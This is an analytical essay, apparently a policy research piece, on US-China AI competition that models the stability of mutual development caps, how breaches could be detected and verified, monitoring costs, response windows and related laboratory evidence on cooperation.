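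The US also has far more computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts its advantage over China at about nine to one and thinks this matters more than a few months' lead in research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and later more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. Parrack says this argument could fail if, for instance, China pooled its computing power and the US couldn't, or if export controls broke down. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks people who expect an American slowdown to let China win misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the false Cold War belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles.

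A breach that gained a few months therefore seems unlikely to be decisive for a country with a ninth of its rival's computing power. It could be more valuable to the rival, or to either country if AI research were already accelerating sharply.

### What a modest slowdown gives up

Amodei says coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. He also says that if democracies slow down alone, they can delay only by as much as they lead. These claims are compatible, because two countries that slow down equally leave the gap between them roughly unchanged.

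The danger of a mutual limit is that one side secretly continues at full speed. If the limit allows three quarters of full speed, a year of cheating gains three months of full-speed progress, compared with twelve under a complete pause. A mild speed limit is therefore less tempting to break, which supports Amodei's view that such a limit gives up little advantage. His argument weakens as progress accelerates. In Gan's scenario, half the progress to the top of the scale comes in the last three months, so even a small difference in speed could then produce a large lead.

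A side loses more by slowing down alone. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day wait Amodei wants would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Gan uses a US lead of four to eight months, a figure that also comes from Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project. If the US adopted the wait by itself, it could lose about half its lead, or more, by the time nearly all white-collar work is automated. The loss would be smaller if Chinese developers learned from American ones and so slowed down too.

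Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates the effect of concrete safety demands at perhaps 1 to 2%, compared with a tenfold American advantage in computing power. The estimate excludes a full pause, so it offers reassurance about ordinary safety rules but not about every proposal to slow down.

### Why close races are more dangerous

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied states that trade safety for speed. They asked how the risk depends on what the states know about each other's capabilities and on the decisiveness of the race, meaning how far a small lead in capability determines who wins. Roussel and colleagues cite this work to support their conclusions that cutting corners is most tempting when rivals are nearly level and that restraint becomes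 easier as the winner's advantage shrinks.

The first conclusion also follows from Roussel and colleagues' formulas. At the lower level of technological uncertainty used earlier, a side level with its rival can raise its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing alone. If one side would win 95% of the time at equal pace, racing alone would raise the leader's chance by only about 4 percentage points and the laggard's by 14.

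Better information could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. It gives states less reason to cut corners if they learn they are far apart, and more if they learn they are level. Roussel and colleagues expect uncertainty about who is ahead to make a pause easier, although they did not model it. If they are right, inspections could make a pause harder by showing two rivals that they are level.

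### The leader's and the laggard's incentives

The leader in a race has less reason than the laggard to break a cap. The table below shows how large the loss from a catastrophe must be before each side keeps the cap. It applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to complete enemies, with the same payoffs for winning and losing as earlier.

| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Leader keeps the cap if the laggard does | Laggard keeps the cap if the leader does | Leader keeps the cap even if the laggard races |
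|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (level) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

A leader that will probably win anyway gains little by breaching a mutual cap, so it would comply even if it hardly feared a catastrophe. The laggard will probably lose if both sides move at the same pace, so it needs a much stronger reason to comply.

Suppose the harm from a catastrophe is 2.5. Two evenly matched rivals could keep a cap if they trusted each other, but if one had an 80% chance of winning, the laggard would breach and the leader would respond by racing. If the harm is 5, inequality makes the cap easier to keep. The leader would keep it whatever the laggard did, and the laggard's best reply would be to keep it too. Evenly matched rivals would still be in an assurance game, where mistrust could start a race.

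When the leader is a 90% favorite and the cost is between 1.0 and 3.7, the leader holds back while the laggard races, a case Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. American critics of a one-sided slowdown fear this outcome, although in the model the leader chooses to hold back because racing would be even worse.

The results of Gan's model also change when one side is ahead. Suppose the leader expects 55% of the control instead of 50%, both under the cap and in an open race. The follower then expects less from either, but its prize for a successful breakout stays the same. The table below shows how likely a breakout must be to succeed before each side prefers it to the cap. It also shows the last month of a 36-month pause in which both sides would still pay for enough monitoring to deter a breach.

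| Leader's share of control | Leader's break-even | Follower's break-even | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 18.9 |
| 55% | 0.75 | 0.62 | 10.8 |
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.57 | 2.9 |

A shift of five percentage points makes the cap end about eight months sooner. If the leader's share were 45%, the cap could last until month 25.7, because the follower would have more to lose. The exact months depend on invented payoffs, but any agreement that gives the follower a smaller share will make breaking out more attractive to the follower.

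China would therefore have a reason to reject permanent second place even if it feared a catastrophe as much as the US did. Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on China's use of data centers abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry objected. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, cited Chinese experts who thought both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalled mentioning US-Soviet nuclear coordination to a Chinese counterpart, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

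Some American proposals aim to preserve the US lead over China. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says the main task is largely to avoid squandering the American advantage by making it easier for China to catch up. In his November essay, Amodei still wanted to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". China would have to slow down while the US kept restricting its access to chips, so it might fall further behind under such an agreement.

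A large American lead could also be dangerous for the US. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt American AI development before the lead became permanent. This risk makes a breach less valuable to the leader. If a breach had a one-in-three chance of provoking a response that restored an open race, its chance of success would be at most 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 it needs even with equal shares. A war would be worse than an open race, so the required chance of success would be higher still.

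### Threats and inducements

One proposed remedy is to make staying out of the agreement worse for the laggard. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein expect China to refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently second. They want the US to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious way to throttle is to restrict chips and other technology.

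Gan's payoffs show when such a threat would help. A follower with a 45% share gets 2.32 from the cap, 0.88 from an open race and 3.2 from a successful breakout, and I hold the last figure fixed here. If American restrictions took 0.6 off its payoff from racing, and the US lifted them when China joined the cap, the follower's break-even chance of success would rise from 0.62 to 0.70. If the restrictions stayed in place under the cap, the payoffs from the cap and the race would both fall by 0.6. The break-even would then drop to 0.49, making a breach more tempting than with no restrictions. The US would therefore have to be willing to impose the restrictions without a deal and to lift them with one.

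Amodei's plan offers China no such relief. The argument for keeping controls anyway is that a country with fewer chips would take longer to break out and be less likely to succeed. In Gan's scenario, the follower catches up in 12 months. Cutting its own research speed by a quarter extends that to 13.5 months, and halving the rate at which it learns from the leader extends it to 14.9, so protecting research secrets might delay the follower more than restricting chips. Gan did not model how feasible or expensive either measure would be.

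The American record makes the threat to withhold chips less convincing. Just Security's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) reports that the two countries escalated trade and technology restrictions in 2025 and then negotiated to roll them back. By the end of that year, the Trump administration was holding off on new export controls for fear of upsetting the truce. Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026) describes how the administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling advanced AI chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it approved sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) argued that fear of trade disruption was driving American policy and that China didn't want the chips. If so, threatening to withhold them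 would have little force.

The Commerce Department's new chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit show that the US doesn't always back down, but they gave China little reason to expect that talking about AI would bring relief from the controls. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Salib's approach would need both controls strict enough for China to mind and a credible offer to trade them away.

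The leader could instead make joining the cap more rewarding. *The IAEA Solution* (Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager, 2022) examines this idea and considers whether sharing knowledge could prevent dangerous technology races. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

In Roussel and colleagues' model, sharing the gains from winning can make a mutual cap much easier to keep. Without sharing, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning keeps the cap only if the loss from a catastrophe is at least 3.1. If the loser is guaranteed 30% of the value of a win, this threshold falls to 1.9, even though the laggard would also receive its share after a breach. If the winner instead gives the loser that 30% out of its own gains, and only when both sides kept the cap, the laggard's threshold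 falls to 0.9, but the leader's rises from almost nothing to 1.3. A mutual cap then becomes possible at 1.3 instead of 3.1.

However, a promise to share after winning would be hard to enforce, because the loser could do little if a country with a decisive advantage kept everything. Benefits shared while the cap is in force are more reliable, because each side can see whether they arrive and can withdraw its own contribution after a breach.

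What the leader shares also matters, because giving the follower chips or research methods could speed up a secret program. In one of Gan's variations, the follower's own research runs at 42% of the leader's speed instead of 13%, and the last supportable month falls from 18.9 to 2.5. Sharing medicines and other products of AI would be less risky in this respect, and sharing safety research might be too. Gan considers an agreement under which the follower matches the leader's safety research for as long as both comply. If this reduced the risk under the cap from 10% to 6.8%, C would rise to 2.6 and the cap could last until month 25.5. Gan assumes that safety research does not improve capabilities, which may not be true in practice.

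If the leader waited at a common ceiling, the laggard could develop openly until it caught up. An equal speed limit would preserve the gap, so China would have reason to prefer a ceiling and the US a speed limit. But a laggard that caught up would be closer to a decisive lead if it then breached. Gan finds that if both sides had equal capabilities and computing power, and a breacher needed the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to win, a cap could last until month 12.4. If six months were enough, the cap could not hold even at the start.

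## How likely is a secret breach to be noticed?

In the running example, a secret breach is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.68. The rival can lower that chance by leaving the cap too, but it has to notice the breach first. Detection therefore involves both the probability that the rival notices and the delay before it does.

Suppose one monitoring system has a 10% chance of finding a secret project each month, while another has a 72% chance but inspects only once a year, in December. Over a calendar year, the two are equally likely to find a project. But if a project starts in January and takes six months, the monthly system has a 47% chance of finding it before it finishes, while the December inspection has no chance.

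Companies delay detection simply by using new models internally before releasing them. In a version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed lag. A firm that starts racing can build a lead during the lag, while its rival still keeps pace with safety research. Whatever the length of the lag, pacing fails at low risk and can hold at high risk. At intermediate risk, it can hold only if the lag is short enough.

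Suppose full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 10% a year and lowers its rival's by 6%, safety research moves at half that speed, and firms discount future profits by 10% a year. If getting ahead of safety research carries a constant 2.5% annual risk of disaster, the longest tolerable delay in detecting a breach is about 2.2 years in the model. It rises to 4.8 years at a 3% risk and 12.5 years at 4%. These limits are too long for a breakout, because a lead in this model raises profits gradually and never lets one firm shut the other out.

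Monitoring can also show that a rival has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each stop developing for good. The first to stop falls behind until its rival learns of the stop and follows. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. But when each firm has only moderate trust that the other is rational, learning somewhat faster can tempt them to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so the two no longer stop at once. If they learn faster still, they are no longer tempted to wait.

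### What a rival can see

A large data center is hard to hide because it uses a lot of electricity, satellites can photograph it, and only a few companies make its chips. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the computing power each country declares. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report on how states could check each other's compliance, every chip inspectors account for leaves less computing power for a hidden project. Secret chip production would make the count inaccurate.

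Finding a chip does not reveal what it is computing. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but computations leave no physical traces, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (2025). A company could therefore train a forbidden model on chips that the cap lets it use to serve customers. The explainer *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* sets out three standards, and its author would be confident that checks could substantially slow such training if any one were met. One standard is to account for more than 95% of the computation. The author knew of no prototype that met any of the three.

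Other breaches need no extra chips. A company could use an unreleased model in its own research more heavily than a speed limit allows. A small team could find a better training method, which would also make any hidden chips more useful. A government can show inspectors what a particular team does, but it can hardly prove that no other team exists.

A government that planned to cheat would look for the least visible way to do it, so a high chance of spotting a new data center doesn't mean a high chance of spotting a breach.

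It is also hard to decide how often to check for breaches. Nuclear inspectors can time their visits by how long a country would need to produce enough uranium for a bomb. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse note that nobody can predict improvements in AI well enough to time inspections that way.

### Recognizing a breach

A rival may see an activity clearly and still not know whether it breaks the agreement. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) starts from the fact that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. States may want to limit the military uses, but they do not want to lose the civilian ones.

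In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) note that the great powers agreed between the world wars to limit their largest warships, which took years to build in open shipyards and were easy to recognize. The powers never agreed to limit air forces, they argue, because factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to bombers and the two industries were hard to tell apart.

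AI is more like the aircraft, because the same chips and engineers can produce a permitted model or a forbidden one, and the two may differ only in degree. New capabilities can also appear unexpectedly, so a developer might exceed the cap by accident. Its rival would then have good evidence of a breach but little evidence that it was deliberate.

### What an alarm means

Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is in breach. Its monitoring raises an alarm in 60% of breaches and in 5% of cases where the rival is complying. Out of 2,000 such cases, 100 would be breaches, and 60 of those would set off an alarm. The rival would be complying in the other 1,900, and 95 of those would set off a false alarm. Only 60 of the 155 alarms, or 39%, would be real.

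| Chance of breach before the alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 5% | 39% |
| 5% | 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 76% |
| 1% | 60% | 5% | 11% |

Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching more breaches. The last row shows a problem for a successful cap, since any single alarm is more likely to be false when both sides reliably comply. Two alarms from independent sources would raise the probability of a breach from 39% to 88%, but only if the sources don't share a mistake. For example, satellite analysts and electricity analysts could both misread the same harmless data center.

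An alarm that is probably false can still end a cap. In the assurance game described earlier, a government that saw a 12% risk of catastrophe needed to be 81% confident that its rival would comply to keep the cap. This alarm lowers its confidence from 95% to 61%, so it would race. A government that saw a 20% risk needed only 44% confidence, so it would keep the cap.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

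The economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analyzed a similar problem in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984). Firms in a cartel agree to limit production, but each sees only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price could mean that a firm cheated or that demand was weak. In the model, whenever the price falls below a set level, the firms compete freely for a fixed time and then return to the agreement.

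The threat of a price war keeps every firm from cheating. Price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough, even though every firm knows the others haven't cheated. The firms have to go through with them because a firm that expected its rivals to forgive a low price would start cheating.

The running example shows the same trade-off. A breach gains the cheater 0.7, and a year of racing leaves each side 1.5 worse off (C minus R). Suppose the parties answer every alarm with a one-year race, return to the cap afterwards, and care about next year as much as this one. With the detection rates above, a breach raises the chance of a race from 5% to 60%. The resulting expected loss is 0.83, which is more than the cheater gains. But either side can set off a false alarm, so two parties that never cheated would start a needless race about once every ten years.

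If the parties waited for two independent alarms before racing, they would have a needless race only about once every 200 years. But a breach would then raise the chance of a race by only 36 percentage points, and the expected loss of 0.54 would be too little to deter cheating. The threat of a two-year race would deter it again, and the parties would still lose far less to needless races than under the first rule.

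This suggests demanding strong evidence of a breach and then responding severely, but that advice suits AI poorly. A cartel can return to restraint after a price war, whereas two years of racing might produce an AI system that one side could use to dominate the other, or that neither could control. The rivals may then be unable to restore the cap.

### Why an innocent party might refuse inspection

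A party under suspicion could try to clear its name by opening its sites. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction by the time the US invaded in 2003, although it planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors instead of opening its sites, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein resisted inspections to protect himself. The US was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Inspectors needed access to his palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programs also handled his personal security. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it how to overthrow him.

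In one model, a state may arm secretly and a rival may monitor it. For a deal to work, monitoring must make cheating likely enough to be caught that the state complies, without revealing so much that the rival would rather use the information to attack or build up its own forces. If no level of monitoring does both, the states cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one. Deterring cheating takes more monitoring when a secret program could succeed quickly or would shift power a lot. A country limited to a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than one limited to none.

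The Cold War offers some support. The US and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze of their nuclear forces in 1964 but reached a similar agreement, SALT I, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos without inspectors. A later treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspectors because those missiles were small and mobile. The US first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower inspections, including a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The Soviet leadership had also changed by then, so better inspections may not fully explain the agreement.

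Coe and Vaynman also find that if monitoring revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that armed would gain no more than it would have without a deal, while keeping the deal would save both states the cost of arming and conflict. This result applies only partly to AI, because a missile is mostly an expense, while a better AI model can also earn money and speed up science. If both rivals value those benefits enough, they are in a deadlock, which monitoring cannot resolve.

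### What an AI inspector could take home

An inspector checking a rival's AI work may see a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, or a description of the training methods. A copy of the weights would give the inspector's side a working model, and the description could help it build its own sooner. Inspections that revealed either would make a breach easier to detect but also more tempting.

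AI Frontiers nevertheless proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies, with access to messages, code and computing records. It argues that this would do little to reduce secrecy, because employees already move between companies and publish their research, and foreign spies can bribe staff or break into networks. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly argues that inspections don't reduce secrecy if intelligence agencies already know everything the inspectors might accidentally reveal.

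That condition is hard to meet. Even if a rival's spies could steal a secret, they may not have done so yet, and official access would be faster, more complete and less risky than theft. The argument is stronger for general research ideas than for weights, which inspectors may not need to copy or even see. China would also have reason to be cautious, because a full list of its chips and their locations could reveal military weaknesses or help an attacker choose targets.

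A neutral inspection agency that reported only whether each side had complied would avoid much of the problem, but each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated it. Iraq's experience gives them reason to doubt that. Devices on the chips could instead confirm compliance without revealing anything else. They would do less to uncover secret teams or new methods, so human inspectors might still need to see more than a company wanted to show.

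### Does verification make a cap more stable?

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) compares two ways to use such devices. In a verification-based agreement, the devices report what chips have computed, but each country can still use its chips as it likes. In a ruleset-based agreement, the devices block forbidden computations, and no country can change the rules alone.

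Aarne and Petrie argue that the first kind may be more stable than the second because it limits how far ahead a breacher can get. When one side detects a breach, it can immediately use its own chips without restriction. Under a ruleset, a country that had secretly found a way around the devices could race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

In one model, mutual restraint is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe are worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, breaching first is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 times the breacher's chance of winning. Keeping the cap is therefore better if the breacher's chance of winning is below 0.74. Very fast detection would keep that chance near 0.5, since the breach would do little more than start an even race.

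The result depends heavily on the value of winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the breacher's chance of winning must stay below 0.56, so the rival would have to notice almost at once. Above about 2.2, even instant detection would not keep the cap in place, because both sides would prefer an even race to restraint. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that losing to a rival is probably better than catastrophe, which makes a breach more tempting. If losing were worth 0.5, the original threshold of 0.74 would fall to 0.61.

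The main objection is that parties to a verification-based agreement can defect suddenly. Both keep large numbers of unrestricted chips, so either could switch them to forbidden work overnight. The other would then do the same, and the race that followed could be faster and more dangerous than the one the cap had prevented. Under a ruleset-based agreement, by contrast, a country that wanted to leave without breaking the devices would have to start making unrestricted chips again, which would give others time to react.

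Aarne and Petrie accept much of this. They add that a more dangerous collapse could discourage a breach, since the breacher would suffer too. But they concede that verification alone would become unstable if a short burst of forbidden work could bring a decisive advantage before the rival responded. With nearly real-time monitoring, the breacher might have to gain that advantage within hours, and in April 2025 they considered such a rapid gain implausible.

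The argument is most convincing for breaches that use monitored chips, because the devices could report those breaches quickly. It is much less convincing for a secret project on unregistered chips. Neither kind of agreement would limit those chips, and the rival might take months to find them, so the breacher's chance of winning could be well above 0.5.

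## How much time is there to answer a breach?

A government that discovers a secret project may already be too late to do anything about it. Suppose a follower breaches a pause while the leader keeps it. The leader can respond before it loses its lead only if

detection delay + delay in acting < catch-up time.

The catch-up time is how long the secret project needs to reach the level at which the leader stands. If it is 12 months, a leader that discovers the project after seven months and takes two more to resume its own work will still be ahead. A leader that takes 11 months to discover it will not. (The leader would also be safe if the pause ended on schedule before the follower caught up.)

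The delay in acting includes the time a government spends deciding whether an alarm is real. Waiting for two independent alarms would prevent many needless races, but the second might arrive months after the first. The response window is the catch-up time minus the delay in acting, or ten months in this example.

### Why a six-month lead can take a year to close

Gan shows why a rival six months behind could take a year, rather than six months, to catch up after the leader stops. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. As the follower gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader, so diffusion slows.

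Let G be the capability gap, a the speed of the follower's own research, and λ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks at the follower's total speed:

dG/dt = −(a + λG).

If the gap is G₀ at the moment of the halt, then after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/λ)e^(−λt) − a/λ.

The follower catches up when G(t) reaches zero. Solving for t gives

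catch-up time = ln(1 + u) / λ, where u = λG₀/a.

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt. If the follower was keeping pace until then, it was moving at a + λG₀, so its lag in months was G₀/(a + λG₀). Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

catch-up time / lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

Without diffusion the ratio is 1, and a six-month lead lasts six months. A ratio of 2 requires u to be about 3.9, which means diffusion supplied 80% of the follower's progress before the halt. For a 12-month catch-up time, λ is then about 0.13. The table tracks this follower after the leader stops.

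| Months since the halt | Share of the gap left | Follower's speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 13% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes more than two thirds of the gap in the first six months and takes another six to close the rest. A leader that resumes after six months is therefore still ahead, but only by about two months of progress at its old pace.

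These formulas assume the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. In Gan's full model, that research speeds up as computing power grows and AI improves, and the fitted diffusion rate is slightly lower, at the 11% a month mentioned earlier. Both versions assume the 12-month figure, which comes from a judgment by the AI Futures Project.

Catching up takes a long time only if the follower does little research of its own. In the full model, a follower six months behind that had kept pace without any diffusion would catch up in 6.0 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months.

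Gan's main scenario may make the follower too weak to represent China. At the same level of capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, the speed the leader would reach with 1.7% of its computing power. Parrack's estimate of a nine-to-one American advantage would give China about 11% of America's computing power. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so China would have a third of the leader's speed. In Gan's variations, a follower with 27% of the leader's speed catches up in 9.1 months and one with 42% in 7.6 months, which implies between eight and nine months for a follower with a third.

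A cap that only slows development protects the leader more than one that halts it. If the leader keeps moving at speed v, the gap settles toward (v − a)/λ instead of falling to zero, and the follower never overtakes as long as v is at least a. In the example, a is a fifth of the leader's normal pace, so a leader moving at half its normal pace would stay ahead of a cheating follower indefinitely. Its lead would still shrink toward 37% of its original size. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in about 6.8 months instead of 12.

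Gan simply assumes that a follower has 12 months to answer a breach by the leader before the breach becomes decisive. Catch-up time does not measure this period, because the leader is ahead from the start.

### Where the four payoffs come from

Whether a response window is long enough depends on what each side could gain or lose. Each of the four payoffs is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe multiplied by the value of what the country then has, minus its costs. The values for survival and control are Gan's, and the risks and costs are assumed.

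| Outcome for one party | Chance of no catastrophe | Survival plus control | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the cap (C) | 90% | 1 + 2 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It alone breaches (T) | 80% | 1 + 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 60% | 1 + 2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Only the rival breaches (S) | 80% | 1 + 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Each side gains 1.5 from a cap compared with a race (C minus R). Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from spending less on development. Neither side would pay more than this total gain to have the cap monitored.

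### How much monitoring deters a breach

In Gan's game, the leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. Refusing starts a race. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring in advance, and each then decides whether to secretly breach the agreement.

While one side is in breach, monitoring produces an average of m findings a month. If a finding arrives within the response window, the other side resumes development and both get R. Otherwise the breacher gets T. This assumes that a government would resume when it could, which is open to doubt.

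The chance that no finding arrives during a window of w months is e^(−mw). A secret breach is therefore worth

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R,

while keeping the cap is worth C. The cost of monitoring does not affect this choice, because both sides have already paid it. Keeping the cap is at least as good as breaching if e^(−mw) is no higher than (C − R)/(T − R), the break-even chance of success of 0.68 in the running example. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters a breach:

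m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w.

With these payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so a 12-month window requires only 0.032 findings a month. At that rate, if a breach went on indefinitely, the first finding would take 31 months on average, and the chance of one within the 12-month window is about 32%.

The other condition is that both sides must be willing to pay. If each unit of monitoring costs a party η, the cap is worth C − ηm after that cost, and the party would rather race if this is less than R. The most it will accept is therefore

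m ≤ (C − R) / η.

Gan sets η at 27, so neither side will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056, findings a month. A shorter window raises the amount of monitoring needed but not the amount the parties will pay for. The two amounts are equal at a window of 6.89 months, and any shorter window requires more monitoring than the parties will pay for.

| Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Cost to each side | Value of the cap after that cost |
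|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 9 | 0.043 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| 6.89 | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 4.4 | 0.087 | 2.35 | 0.15 |

A race is worth 1.0 to each side. With a window of 4.4 months, the parties could still deter a breach, but monitoring would reduce each side's payoff by more than the 1.5 that side gains by avoiding a race. Any delay in acting adds directly to the catch-up time the agreement requires. If a leader took two months to resume, the follower's catch-up time would have to be at least 8.89 months. Growing computing power also shortens the window as a pause goes on, so an agreement that is possible on the first day may not be possible later.

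Nobody knows what monitoring would cost, and the result depends heavily on it. If it costs half of Gan's figure, the critical window falls to 3.45 months, and even a follower with the leader's computing power could join a deal. If it costs twice that figure, the window rises to 13.8 months, and the main scenario fails from the start. A 12-month window can support an agreement only if η is no higher than 47.

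The assumed cost of development matters at least as much. Gan treats developing AI as a net expense, which makes a cap more attractive, but companies develop better models largely because they can sell them. If development earned enough to reduce a country's net cost from 0.8 to 0.2, the same as under a pause, T would rise to 3.8 and R to 1.6, and the gain from the cap would drop from 1.5 to 0.9. Deterrence would then require a 59% chance of timely detection, and the critical window would be about 27 months, so a 12-month window would be far too short.

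Gan also assumes that every finding is true. False alarms would sometimes end a cap that both sides were keeping, so the cap would be worth less and the parties would give up less to preserve it. Even if both conditions hold, a race remains an equilibrium, so the conditions make an agreement possible but don't guarantee that the rivals would choose it.

### Most breakouts would still succeed

With the minimum monitoring needed to deter a breach, a follower that breached anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. The cap holds only because the 32% chance of ending up in an open race is just enough to deter the follower.

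This leaves the leader no margin for misjudging the follower. If the follower privately valued a successful breakout at 3.5 instead of 3.2, breaching would be worth 2.7 to it and keeping the cap 2.5. It would breach, and the leader would probably find out too late.

A government might want monitoring that made success unlikely as well as unattractive. Keeping the breacher's chance of success below some level β requires

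m ≥ ln(1/β) / w.

To hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10% over a 12-month window, the parties would need 0.19 findings a month, six times the minimum for deterrence. This would cost each side 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the cap. Even if both spent their entire gain on monitoring, a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. Monitoring would have to become about 71% cheaper before they would pay for enough to reach 10%.

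A leader that thought a successful breakout would be irreversible might reasonably refuse an agreement on these terms, even if, in the model, its rival had no reason to cheat. To accept, it would have to be very sure of the rival's payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.

### Reaction speed in the laboratory

Experiments provide good evidence that people cooperate more when they can respond quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma in 60-second periods. The computer matched every player with a new partner after each period, and sessions ran for 32 to 36 periods. Mutual cooperation paid C = 10 and cooperating alone paid S = 0. The experimenters set the payoff from defecting alone (the temptation, T) at 14 or 18 and the payoff from mutual defection (R) at 4 or 8.

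In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment, saw the other's choice almost at once, and earned continuously throughout the minute. Another version divided the minute into eight steps, and players learned the other's choice only at the end of each step. In the one-shot version, a single choice determined the payoff for the whole period. The table shows the median share of time pairs spent in mutual cooperation once behavior had settled.

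| T | R | Continuous | Eight steps | One shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 | 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | | 89% | 25% | 0% |

With continuous play, the median player answered a defection in 0.62 seconds, about 1% of the period. Defecting therefore nearly always gained a player less than one cent. Most players who broke off cooperation did so in the last three seconds, when their partner had little time to retaliate.

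Friedman and Oprea then varied the number of steps from two to 60, with T at 18 and R at 4. Cooperation never took hold with two or four steps, but with 60 it was nearly as common as in continuous play. It fell almost in a straight line as the reaction delay grew, close to their prediction:

share of time in cooperation = 1 − √2 × Tτ/(C − R),

where τ is the delay as a fraction of the whole game. With eight steps, this predicts 47%, and the median pair managed 50%. The experimenters varied the delay within the same sessions, so differences between groups of students can't explain the pattern.

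On the experiment's scale, the payoffs in the running example become T = 13.7 and R = 2.1, which is slightly more favorable to cooperation than the payoffs in any of the four versions. But the experiment paid players continuously, so a player who defected for half a second earned the temptation payoff only for that half second and could then go back to cooperating. When someone defected with more than ten seconds left, the pair returned to mutual cooperation 85% of the time. A breakout in AI might instead bring one large and lasting gain that no later response could take away.

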